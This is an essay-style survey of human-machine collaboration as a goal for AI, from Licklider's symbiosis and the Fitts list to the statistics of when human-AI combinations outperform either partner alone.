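# Human-machine collaboration as an alternative to full machine intelligence

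## The proposal and the argument for it

Human-machine collaboration, as a goal for artificial intelligence (AI), means building machines that work on problems with people, each making up for the other's weaknesses. Its supporters contrast it with the better-known goal of full machine intelligence, which means building a machine that can do the whole range of human cognitive work without a human partner. Human-machine collaboration has had several names since 1960, including man-computer symbiosis, intelligence augmentation and, most recently, complementary intelligence.

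The two goals lead to different engineering. A group pursuing full machine intelligence can measure its progress by how much of a task the machine finishes without help, while a group pursuing collaboration also has to study which of the machine's mistakes a person would notice and in what form the two can pass a half-finished problem back and forth. Tony McCaffrey, chief technology officer of Innovation Accelerator, argued for collaboration in a newspaper in 2017, after the program AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best players at the board game Go. AlphaGo's programmers could not explain why it chose particular moves, and McCaffrey doubted that managers would stake a company on advice that could not be explained. He recommended designing systems in which people and computers offset each other's weaknesses, instead of worrying about whether computers will overtake people.

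Cognitive scientists have recently taken up the same cause. In the conference talk *Designing Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez (2026) writes that "the next frontier in AI is not building ever more powerful models" and calls instead for systems built around models of human learning, memory and decision making. *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, a journal article from the same year, sketches ways to combine such models with large data-driven ones, such as using a cognitive model to produce human-like training data. One critic objects, roughly, that this returns to imitating the mind. *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation* argues that AI trained on records of human behaviour already picks up human-like regularities, so a separate class of "cognitive" systems has little practical significance. The disagreement is about method. Modelling how people think belongs to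 full machine intelligence only when the aim is to do without people rather than to help them.

### Licklider and Engelbart

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider borrowed the term "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree depends on a single insect for pollination, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider wanted people and computers to be coupled that closely, and he distinguished this from two existing arrangements. In one, a person directs everything and the machine only extends an arm or an eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and leave human operators to fill the gaps. Licklider observed that these operators "are there more to help than to be helped".

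His evidence that people needed a partner came from a log of his own technical work, with himself as the only subject. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to write down what he did during the hours he regarded as work. At first he mainly kept records, so he logged less detail than he had planned. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think: finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. He once needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. After he had spent several hours converting their figures, he saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was manageable.

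Licklider acknowledged that one man's diary was thin evidence, and he hoped that his habits were untypical but feared that they were typical. The diary supports the limited claim that a good part of technical thinking in 1957 consisted of operations a computer could do faster. But nobody could foresee the order in which these operations would come up, and the computers of the day ran only procedures that someone had fixed in advance. Licklider illustrated the problem by imagining a commander who directs a battle with such a computer. The commander formulates the problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer, and next week, after the battle is over, receives a sheet of paper twenty feet long, full of numbers that suggest a tactic worth simulating.

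Licklider proposed a division of roles. People would set the goals, formulate hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle events so unlikely that no program had a routine for them. The computer would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations, draw graphs and do the clerical work between decisions. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, though Licklider gave it "a clearly secondary status" in those areas, an assignment that no longer fits what computers can do. Hardly any of the necessary equipment existed, and much of the paper is a list of what engineers still had to build.

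Licklider did not expect symbiosis to be permanent. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of its functions, and he conceded the distant future to them to avoid arguing with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", counting himself among the enthusiasts. A study group working on Air Force problems had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative in intellectual history, however long they lasted. He also qualified his claim that only humans would set the goals, saying it would hold "at least in the early years".

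Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, extended the design problem from the computer to the whole system in which a person uses it. By augmenting intellect he meant increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. In his example, an architect works at a large display screen with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect enters a slab floor and concrete walls, the computer redraws the hillside site, and a glare check shows that a window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The system also includes the person's language, methods and training, and Engelbart argued that a change in any part alters the others. To show the effect of a worse tool, he tied a pencil to a brick and found that his writing became slower, larger and less precise. He asked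 what kind of civilisation would have developed with such a tool. He called the organisation of parts "synergetic" when its effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects. Because better tools help people devise better methods, which in turn help them make better tools, he expected improvement to continue until every contributing discipline stopped advancing.

### An interim or a lasting alternative

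"Collaboration" can refer to two different positions. In the interim version, people and machines work together only until machines can do the work alone. In the lasting version, collaboration is the better goal at every stage, and full machine intelligence is the wrong target. Readers often confuse the two because supporters of either would build much the same system today. They disagree about what the system is for and what should happen once the machine can do the work without a person.

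Licklider explicitly presented human-machine collaboration as an interim arrangement, but the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued bluntly in *The Computer Scientist as Toolsmith II* (1996) that its advantage would last. Brooks thought that the original goals of AI had "sent the discipline off in the wrong direction" and had absorbed too many of the best minds of a generation. He summarized his alternative as IA > AI, where IA stands for intelligence-amplifying systems. His claim is much stronger than Licklider's because he held that amplifying systems can win "at any given level of available systems technology". On this view, progress in AI also improves the tools people use, so a person with such a tool should stay ahead of a machine working alone. As a test, Brooks wanted the world chess champion, once beaten by a computer, to play it again with the help of a suitable chess tool,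 and he said he would bet on the champion. Garry Kasparov later helped to bring about something close to that contest in centaur chess, where a human and a chess program play as one side.

McCaffrey and Spector, in *An approach to human–machine collaboration in innovation*, give a different reason for lasting collaboration. They argue that neither people nor computers can ever list all the features of an object that might matter to an invention, and that the two overlook different ones. They therefore designed a diagram that both can work on. Their argument depends on a limit they believe applies to both partners, whereas Brooks's depends on a comparison of performance that anyone can check with a machine and some volunteers.

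Engelbart is harder to place. His chain of improvements has no end date, which puts him nearer to the lasting version, but his case for augmentation does not depend on machines failing when they work alone. In *Letter to Vannevar Bush and Program On Human Effectiveness*, he named artificial intelligence research as perhaps the most useful guide for his own programme's early work. *Two computer scientists, two visions*, an article from the consultancy Roland Berger, therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it describes the computing of the early 1960s as a contest between two laboratories on either side of Stanford University. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", founded one of them to design a thinking machine. The other was Engelbart's, and its aim was different.

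Current writers often leave open whether the collaboration would be lasting. In *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (2026), Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues hold that the question is no longer whether people and AI will collaborate but how to structure the collaboration, which fits either version of the proposal. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Do Human and Machine Minds Have to Offer Each Other?* (2026), an overview of a journal issue on psychology and AI, reports that most of the contributors reject the view of AI as a rival that will replace people. Among them, Katherine Collins and colleagues imagine partnerships that grow more useful over time, which is closer to the lasting version. Iris van Rooij and Olivia Guest dissent in the same issue, arguing that psychology and AI both have weak foundations and that joining them makes matters worse.

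### Synergy, human augmentation and replacement

Whether a combination succeeds depends on what one compares it with. A combination here is a human and a machine working on the same task, however they divide the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. A combination achieves human augmentation if it performs better than the human alone, and synergy if it performs better than either the human or the machine alone.

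Suppose that a person judges 70 per cent of cases correctly, a machine 80 per cent, and the two together 75 per cent. The pair shows human augmentation without synergy. A manager who compares the person's work before and after the machine arrived sees five more correct answers in every hundred. Replacement, in which the machine does the task alone, would have given ten more than the person alone.

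Whether a combination counts as synergy also depends on how well the machine does alone. If the machine had scored 65 per cent, the same combined score of 75 per cent would count as synergy. A combination can therefore lose its synergy without getting any worse, because someone has built a better machine. The distinction between synergy and augmentation hardly mattered in 1960, because no computer could do alone the work that Licklider described, so whatever beat the person also beat the machine. In his summary, Licklider promises only augmentation: the partnership will be much more effective than "man alone".

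Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who praise the potential of human-AI systems usually have synergy in mind, since otherwise they would just use whichever partner is better. Some combinations achieve synergy, while others only improve on the human alone. In one set of experiments they discuss, participants worked with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time, first on fake hotel reviews and then on pictures of birds, with the same interface and participant pool. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the combination scored 69, which was still below the AI's score. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the combination scored 90, better than either partner. The review result is more typical. In the newest pooled analysis, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, the average combination beat the human alone but did worse than the better partner.

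Augmentation without synergy can still be worth having when law, ethics or safety rules out using the machine alone. A single accuracy figure can also hide differences in how much harm errors do. In an article from Carnegie Mellon University, the machine-learning professor Aarti Singh points out that an AI that misses a cancer does more harm than one that raises a false alarm. If most of the machine's 20 errors were missed cancers and most of the combination's 25 were false alarms, a hospital could reasonably prefer the combination.

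### The five premises

Put together from these writers, the full case for collaboration runs as follows.

1. Human and machine strengths differ.
2. A combination can therefore beat both the human alone and the machine alone.
3. People and interfaces can capture that gain in practice.
4. The gain lasts as machines improve.
5. Collaboration has better consequences than replacement, and people can choose it.

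It is easy to overlook the step from what is possible (premise 2) to what people achieve (premise 3). In the invented example, the machine gets 20 cases in every hundred wrong. Suppose the person gets 15 of those 20 right. Someone who always knew which partner to believe would then score 95 per cent. The combination scored 75 because, although the partners' different strengths made a gain possible, the person could not tell when to believe the machine and when to rely on their own judgement.

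The interim version needs only premises 1 to 3, and only for the tasks and machines of its own period. It does not include the claim that the gain will last. It also does not depend on collaboration having better consequences than replacement, because as long as the combination performs better, that is reason enough to use it.

The lasting version needs premises 4 and 5 as well. Even if Brooks's formula, a form of premise 4, held everywhere, collaboration would need further defence because employers also count costs. A firm may prefer a machine that does slightly worse than the combination but saves a salary, so defenders of collaboration must also show that it is worth choosing and that the choice is open. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson's warning about a "Turing Trap" concerns the pull away from collaboration. Where the combination's gain does not last, defenders must rely on premise 5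 alone and argue for keeping people in the work despite some loss of accuracy, on grounds such as safety or human control.

The same evidence can therefore weaken one version much more than the other. If a machine working alone overtakes every human-machine combination at some task, Brooks's formula is false for that task, whereas for Licklider the interim period of collaboration has ended there, as he said it would.

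## What people and machines are each said to do better

Collaboration has a point only if people and machines differ in ways that matter to the work. The best-known attempt to describe these differences is a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors wrote for the US National Research Council. They wanted a general answer to how work should be divided between people and machines, so they listed six things that people did better and five that machines did better. The table below shortens their wording. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the original list in full.

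| People ahead in 1951 | Machines ahead in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing all of it |
| Keeping a large store of knowledge for years and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
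| Reasoning inductively, from particular cases to a general rule | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Many engineers came to treat the list as a design rule, automating whatever machines did better and giving the rest to the operator. Fitts and his co-authors had been more careful, comparing people with "present-day machines" and adding that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". Researchers still test the idea. *Fitts' List Revisited* (2025) is an experiment on how a person and a robot should divide the control of position and force in a shared physical task.

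### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox, that tasks easy for people tend to be hard for computers, and vice versa. This fits much of Fitts's table. Moravec found it "comparatively easy to make computers exhibit adult level performance" on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. A common explanation is that evolution refined sight and movement over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent, so people find it hard even though it may not be complicated.

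A second explanation is that people struggle to put into words how they do some of the things they do best. The AI researcher Marvin Minsky observed that we are least aware of what our minds do best, and the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we know more than we can tell. A programmer can write down the steps of long division but not the steps by which they recognise a friend's face. On this account, the paradox applies to machines that need explicit instructions, and it should weaken once machines learn from examples instead.

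Fitts argued in 1962 that if we understood how a person performs a function, we could build a machine to do it, and that failure to build one showed only our ignorance of psychology. Machine learning made that understanding unnecessary. Engineers built good face recognisers without first working out how people recognise faces. Even driving, which combines perception with movement, no longer fits the paradox well. In *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans* (Bittel, 2026), Aarti Singh says that on some analyses San Francisco's driverless taxis do well on certain safety measures.

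### Fitts's list in late 2026

*Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List* (de Winter and Hancock, 2015) reports a survey in which 249 engineering students and 2,948 online respondents from 103 countries judged whether people or machines did better at each entry on the list. They put machines ahead on detection, perception and long-term memory, all of which Fitts had given to people. But the survey measured opinion, so each entry still has to be checked against evidence of what machines can do. By late 2026, AI had at least partly overturned all six entries on the human side.

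By detection, Fitts meant noticing very faint light and sound. The closest result for AI comes from breast screening, where the signal is a slight mark on a scan. Bittel cites a 2022 study of nearly 1.2 million mammograms, in which a radiologist paired with an AI had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) 2.6 percentage points higher than a radiologist alone. The AI evidently helped catch cancers that radiologists would have missed, but this comparison does not show whether AI alone would outperform them.

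The evidence on pattern recognition is more direct. De Winter and Dodou cite work from 2009 in which computers, under certain conditions, surpassed people at recognising faces and lip-reading. Pattern recognition has since become a standard item in lists of what machines do better, for instance in *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on human-AI teams.

Machines overtook people in long-term memory in February 2011, when IBM's program Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, a contest in recalling the right fact at the right moment. Machine recall can still be unreliable. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that language models may confidently present invented or outdated information, and they want people to check it.

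The 1951 report stated that nobody had succeeded in building a machine that could reason inductively. Machine learning is induction, since the program infers a general rule from particular cases. Cleotilde Gonzalez gave a small example in June 2026. Her models start out predicting a person's choices at little better than chance, and in some controlled laboratory tasks they have reached up to 95 per cent accuracy after watching a few dozen decisions. Even a modest success refutes the claim that no machine can reason inductively.

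It is harder to judge whether people or machines improvise better. The machines of 1951 followed fixed procedures, but in February 2026 Gonzalez and colleagues described systems that adjust their advice as circumstances change, and language models that propose alternatives or argue against a plan to expose its hidden assumptions. The contrast between flexible people and rigid machines therefore no longer holds. Gonzalez and colleagues also point out that AI can fail silently in unfamiliar conditions, which is where a person would need to improvise.

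*From testbeds to high-stakes work* counts judgment as a human strength, along with creativity and social intelligence. "Judgment" can mean estimating what will happen or deciding which outcome is worth having. A pooled analysis from 2000 had already found statistical prediction competitive with human judgment in the first sense, as the psychologist Paul Meehl's earlier comparison of clinicians and formulas would suggest. No test of accuracy could disprove that people have better judgment in the second sense.

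All five entries on the machine side still hold. Computers became about a billion times faster between 1951 and 2011, by de Winter and Dodou's count, and their lead over people in calculation and routine work has grown.

### Four kinds of difference

Like the term "judgment", all lists of what people and machines do better mix differences that have separate causes and last for different lengths of time. It helps to distinguish absolute skill, comparative advantage, information and authority.

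A difference in absolute skill means that one partner does a task better than the other when both have the same information. Most of Fitts's entries are of this kind. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues call it capability asymmetry in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). They attribute it to how each partner processes information, since people draw on a lifetime's experience of the physical and social world, while an AI draws on its training data and can detect very small variations.

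Comparative advantage depends on what each partner gives up by doing a task. The economist David Ricardo used the idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even if one produces everything with less labour.

| Output in one hour | Invoices checked | or letters answered |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 5 |
| Machine | 100 | 10 |

Suppose an office has letters to answer and invoices to check. In an hour, a machine can answer 10 letters or check 100 invoices, and a person can answer 5 letters or check 10 invoices. The machine is better at both tasks, but the person has the comparative advantage in letters, because the person gives up only 2 invoice checks to answer a letter and the machine gives up 10. If the office needs 5 letters answered an hour, the person can answer them while the machine checks 100 invoices. If the machine answers the letters instead, it has time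 to check only 50 invoices and the person can check 10, for a total of 60.

This argument reassures people more than it should. An hour of the person's work saves half an hour of machine time, so the arrangement saves money only while that half hour costs more than the person's hour, but software is cheap to copy. Comparative advantage guarantees that there is something useful for the person to do, but not that anyone will pay a living wage for it. Dividing the work this way also increases the amount that gets done without making any single answer more accurate.

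One partner may have information about a case that the other lacks. In an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI estimated house prices from a table of figures. Participants saw its estimate and a photograph of the house, which the AI did not have. A second experiment, on classifying images, tested differences in skill, using two AI models whose abilities differed from people's to different degrees. Both kinds of difference increased the possible gain from combining person and AI, as well as the gain participants achieved, and the combinations outperformed both partners. The machine can also have information that the person lacks. For example, a driving system may use laser measurements of distance that the driver cannot see.

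Authority over goals is the right to decide what the work is for and the duty to answer for the result. Gonzalez and colleagues reserve it for people, arguing that an AI has no values of its own and cannot bear responsibility, so people should set the goals and constraints and sign off on consequential decisions. A person can hold this authority even if the machine is better at every step of the work, much as a patient chooses between operations that only the surgeon can perform. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that where the AI is more accurate, only ethical and legal grounds of this kind explain why a person takes part at all.

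### The broken leg

In 1954, Meehl gave the classic example of a person having information that a formula lacks. A formula predicts from a man's habits whether he will go to the cinema on a particular evening, but an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so the observer should overrule it.

When Meehl was writing, many psychologists distrusted applying statistics to individuals. Gordon Allport, for example, held that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so. Allport's view is plainly right in the case of the broken leg, because the observer knows a fact that sets this man apart from others with the same habits. But people believe they have found such facts more often than they have. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl later wrote,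 in a passage reproduced on the website CogSci Summaries, that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. In 20 cases there is a real exception, a "broken leg", and the formula is wrong in all of them. An observer who reverses only those 20 predictions raises the score to 820. But suppose the observer sees 100 exceptions, of which 20 are real and 80 are ordinary cases. The formula was right in about 65 of those 80, so reversing them loses 65 correct answers and gains 15. The final score is about 770, which is 30 lower than the formula's score without the observer. With these numbers, an observer who catches all 20 real exceptions improves the score only if they reverse no more than 31 ordinary cases.

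How often decisive facts occur depends on the task. Few cinema-goers have a broken leg, but in the house-price experiment every case came with a photograph that the AI lacked. When the missing information always comes from the same source, the person only has to use that source and does not need to spot exceptions.

Regular information is also the easiest to give to a machine. Hemmer and colleagues note that some information is unavailable to an AI for technical or economic reasons. Those reasons can disappear if, for example, someone photographs the houses and trains a model on the pictures. Rare facts are harder to provide for in advance, because nobody can list them all. The computer scientist John McCarthy gave the example of using a rowing boat to cross a river. To say when the boat will get you across, you must mention oars and rowlocks, and however many conditions you add, someone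 can think of another. AI researchers call this the qualification problem.

But a machine that reads ordinary language does not need the full list. The observer can type "he broke his leg this morning" and let the machine work out what follows. The person still supplies information, but whether they should also make the decision remains open. Knowledge that people cannot easily state, such as an experienced nurse's sense that a patient looks wrong, is still hard to hand over. Gonzalez and colleagues regard this tacit, bodily knowledge as crucial in ambiguous situations. It is also hardest to tell a real exception from a false one when the judgment rests on this kind of knowledge.

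### Cognitive AI and machine AI

In *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, Gonzalez and Tailia Malloy propose giving the machine a model of the person it works with, which may help if the two differ. They distinguish cognitive AI, which models how people perceive, learn and decide, from machine AI, which reaches high performance through large-scale optimisation on data. Cognitive AI is easier for people to interpret, while machine AI is more precise and handles large problems better.

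The article proposes four ways of joining machine AI and cognitive AI. Embedding integration aligns the machine's internal representations with human ones, so that, roughly, things people regard as similar are also close together for the machine. In instruction encoding, machine AI translates goals into a form that cognitive AI can use. The third, training agents, uses cognitive AI to guide machine AI and supply it with human-like data. Coevolving agents, the most ambitious, would adapt to each other and improve together over time.

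Cai, Gonzalez and colleagues give examples in *Cognitive AI* of what a model of human thinking might add. For public health programmes that cannot reach everybody, the researchers combine a standard method for allocating scarce help with a model in which people's memories fade and their attention varies. They hope to predict who will stay engaged better than an ordinary neural network can. In simulated rescue missions, human-AI pairs coordinated better when the AI could infer its partner's hidden preferences. Neither example yet shows what would happen in the field, because the better public health predictions are still an aim and the rescue missions were simulated.

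*Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*, a reply to a closely related proposal by Gonzalez and Hoda Heidari, contains the objection that if human thinking is noisy and biased, a machine that copies it will also copy the faults a good partner ought to correct. The objection is strongest against training on human-like data, since partners who make the same errors cannot correct each other. It is weaker when the cognitive model is used only to predict the person, because a program can predict that a tired radiologist will overlook something without overlooking it too.

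### The objection that lists go out of date

Fitts came to regret his list, writing in 1962 that he had fallen into "the trap of trying to make a list" and calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". Any list of human strengths describes only the time when it was written, and the human column of his list has since gone out of date.

de Winter and Dodou defended the list in 2011 as a theory of automation. People automate a function once machines surpass them at it, they argued, and the list captures that regularity. They added that the operators of highly automated systems were still perceiving patterns, reasoning inductively and improvising, just as Fitts had said. Fifteen years later that evidence has dated too. And the regularity, if it holds, is bad news for lasting collaboration, because every entry that crosses to the machine's column becomes a reason to take a person off the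 task. Nehemiah Jordan had seen this in 1963: to the extent that people are comparable to machines, machines can replace them.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods went further in 2002 and denied that people and computers have fixed strengths, because automating a task changes what people are good at, often in ways nobody intended. The 1951 report gives the example of a pilot who relies on the autopilot and loses some skill in flying by hand. *A rose by any other name...would probably be given an acronym* (Hoffman, Feltovich and colleagues, 2002) presented an "Un-Fitts list", which emphasises what machines need people for, such as keeping them aligned with the real world. These critics better explain how work changes, but de Winter and Dodou reasonably reply that an engineer cannot use this account to decide whether to automate a given function.

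A better reply from defenders of collaboration is that private information and the right to set goals do not depend on skill. A program that outperforms every doctor at diagnosis still lacks facts that the patient has told nobody, and its accuracy gives it no right to choose the treatment. Both differences could therefore remain even if machines surpassed people at everything Fitts listed as a human strength.

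But private information and authority support only part of the proposal. Someone who holds private information may be needed only to pass it on. Authority gives people a reason to stay in charge even where they don't improve accuracy, so it supports the case against replacement (premise 5) more than the claim that a combination performs better (premise 2). Using authority well also takes some skill, since a manager who cannot follow the machine's reasoning may approve whatever it recommends. The reply is most convincing where the same person has both the information and the authority, as with decisions that depend on their own wishes. A patient who must choose between a longer life and fewer side effects has information the machine lacks and also has the right to decide. Even if a model could predict the choice correctly 95 times in 100, the patient would still need to consent.

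## When a combination can outperform both partners

Different strengths make a combination more accurate only if they lead the partners to make different mistakes. A radiologist and a program that miss the same tumours will still miss them together, however differently they work. If the answer is a number, averaging the two estimates partly cancels errors in opposite directions. If the answer is yes or no, conflicting answers can't be averaged, so someone has to work out which partner is right.

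### Averaging two estimates

Suppose a house is worth £300,000. A person values it at £280,000 and a machine at £310,000. The average, £295,000, is closer than either. But if the person had said £330,000, both would have been too high, and no average of the two could have beaten the machine. On a single case, averaging beats both partners only if the truth lies between their estimates. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets a strict test of this kind, using whichever partner is closer on each case as the benchmark. The usual test of synergy is easier, because the average only has to beat the partner who does better over many cases.

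Whether it can do so depends on three quantities. Let s_h be the spread (standard deviation) of the person's errors and s_m the spread of the machine's, and assume that both sets of errors average out to zero. Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is positive if the partners tend to be wrong in the same direction and zero if their errors are unrelated. If the person's estimate gets weight w and the machine's gets 1 − w, the combined error has variance (spread squared)

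w²s_h² + (1 − w)²s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_m

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives the best weight on the person:

w = (s_m² − r·s_h·s_m) / (s_h² + s_m² − 2r·s_h·s_m)

The denominator is the variance of the difference between the two estimates, so it is positive unless they always coincide. The best weight is therefore positive only if the numerator is, which requires r to be below s_m/s_h. A more accurate machine lowers this limit, so the person's errors must be less correlated with the machine's for the person to contribute.

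If a person's errors have twice the spread of the machine's, with s_h = 2 and s_m = 1, the limit on r is 0.5. With r = 0.2, the person can help, and the best weight for the person's estimate is 0.6/4.2, or about 0.14.

| Weight on the person | Variance of the combined error |
|---|---|
| 0 (machine alone) | 1.00 |
| 0.14 (best) | 0.91 |
| 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 (equal weights) | 1.45 |
| 1 (person alone) | 4.00 |

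The best combination of the two estimates has about 9 per cent less variance than the machine's estimate alone. If the person's estimate has a weight above 0.29, the combination is worse than the machine's estimate alone. With equal weights, its variance is 45 per cent higher than the machine's.

If the machine improves until s_m = 0.3 and nothing else changes, the limit falls to 0.15, below the correlation of 0.2, and the best weight for the person's estimate becomes about −0.01. In principle, it helps to move the machine's estimate very slightly away from the person's, but this reduces the variance by less than 1 per cent, so for practical purposes the person has nothing to add. If the errors had been unrelated, the person would have kept a positive weight of about 0.02.

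*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that helps to explain the limit. In the model, the evidence about a case is a large pool of equally informative clues. The person and the machine each average the clues they have seen, and any clues they share make their errors correlate. The correlation r reaches s_m/s_h exactly when the machine has every clue that the person has. The person's estimate should then get no weight, because the machine has already used everything in it. If the person has even one clue that the machine lacks, the best weight for their estimate is positive, though it may be tiny. A correlation above the limit, as in the second example, needs another cause, such as a person who makes the machine's mistakes in exaggerated form.

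The weighting formula also assumes that somebody knows s_h, s_m and r. A constant bias does little harm, since anyone who knows of it can subtract it. An unknown correlation matters more, and measuring it requires a record of both partners' estimates on cases where the true answer later became known.

### Settling yes-or-no disagreements

Suppose that a person judges 80 of 100 cases correctly and a machine judges 90 correctly, with their successes and failures falling as follows.

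| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 74 | 6 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 4 |

Someone who always knew which partner to believe would score 96, missing only the 4 cases in which both are wrong. Both are right in 74 cases, so the result depends on the 22 in which they disagree. The machine is right in 16 of those, or 73 per cent, and whoever settles them has to do better than that to beat the machine's total of 90. Tossing a coin would give a total of 85. Even someone who settled 70 per cent of the disagreements correctly would score only about 89.

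Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that if the machine is the more accurate partner, and nobody changes an answer both partners agree on, synergy occurs exactly when overrulings of the machine are right more often than wrong. Five correct overrulings and four wrong ones would raise the score from 90 to 91. This is the same requirement as before, because a person who never overrules the machine already settles 73 per cent of the disagreements correctly.

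Clinicians do not always meet this condition. In one dataset that Campagner and colleagues analyse, radiologists classifying knee scans disagreed with a simulated AI and kept their own answer 440 times, and were right in 202 of those cases. Their final accuracy was 77 per cent, below the AI's 80 per cent. In all four of the study's datasets without synergy, clinicians lost far more correct answers by ignoring the AI than by giving in to it. This suggests a different explanation from that of Campagner and colleagues, who call this kind of failure a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

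The ceiling of 96 holds only if people never change an answer on which they and the machine agree. Someone who reconsiders after seeing the machine's answer may reject a mistake that both had made. In a bowel-lesion study that Campagner and colleagues include, endoscopists did this 245 times, but they also abandoned a correct shared answer 173 times.

For yes-or-no answers, the correlation between errors depends on how many mistakes the partners share. If their errors were independent, a person who is wrong 20 per cent of the time and a machine that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would both be wrong in 2 cases out of 100. In the example, they are both wrong in 4. The correlation is the difference between these two rates divided by the product of the two standard deviations, (0.04 − 0.02)/0.12, or about 0.17. The next table keeps the partners' accuracy at 80 and 90 per cent and changes only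 how many mistakes they share.

| Cases both get wrong | Error correlation | Score with perfect selection | Disagreements the machine gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.17 | 100 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| 2 | 0 | 98 | 18 of 26 (69%) |
| 4 | 0.17 | 96 | 16 of 22 (73%) |
| 8 | 0.50 | 92 | 12 of 14 (86%) |
| 10 | 0.67 | 90 | 10 of 10 (100%) |

As the overlap grows, the possible gain shrinks and becomes harder to achieve. In the last row, the person makes every mistake the machine makes, so no way of choosing between them can beat the machine.

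Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim that above a critical correlation between the partners' errors, no rule based on their answers and confidence can outperform both partners. Their figures are hard to accept. They write that two partners who are each right 80 per cent of the time can gain only if their errors correlate below 0.8, but their own formula gives a cut-off of 3.2 for that case, and no correlation can exceed 1. They describe the formula as exact only when accuracy is near 50 per cent, where there is little reason to consult either partner.

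### Human and machine errors on the same images

The overlap between human and machine errors is an empirical question. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, distorted each of 1,200 photographs at four levels of noise. Their 145 participants sorted the images into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five neural networks, each trained on the distorted images to four different degrees, classified the same images.

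The researchers then built a model that combines a person's one-word confidence rating with a network's 16 numerical scores. It assumes that each classifier, human or machine, gives every label a score. The correct label tends to score higher than the others, but the scores are noisy, and the noise may be correlated between the two partners. The model uses the network's scores directly and infers the person's scores from their choice and confidence. After training on images with known answers, it estimates the most probable label for new ones.

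The scores of a person and a network correlated at about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. As a result, adding a network to a person could help more than adding a second person, even if the network was less accurate than the person. Similarly, adding a person to a network could help more than adding a second network, even if the second network was more accurate than the person.

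Steyvers and colleagues compared mixed pairs with pairs of humans and pairs of machines, which is a harder test than comparing them with the better single partner. Their formulas show why the easier test would have told them little. Let q_h and q_m measure how clearly each partner's scores separate the correct label from the wrong ones, suppose that both sets of scores are equally noisy, and let ρ be their correlation. The best combination then separates the labels with a strength whose square is

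(q_h² + q_m² − 2ρ·q_h·q_m) / (1 − ρ²)

If the machine is the better partner, this is greater than q_m² unless ρ equals q_h/q_m. If every parameter is known, a statistical model can therefore nearly always improve on the better partner, if only slightly, because it can even give the weaker partner a negative weight.

A human-machine pair can outperform both two humans and two machines only when the partners are fairly well matched. Under the formulas, the mixed pair does best only when q_m is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times q_h. This assumes correlations of 0.33 between human and machine scores, 0.62 between humans and 0.71 between machines, which are close to the researchers' estimates. If human and machine scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4. Above the upper limit, pairing the machine with a second machine works better than pairing it with a person.

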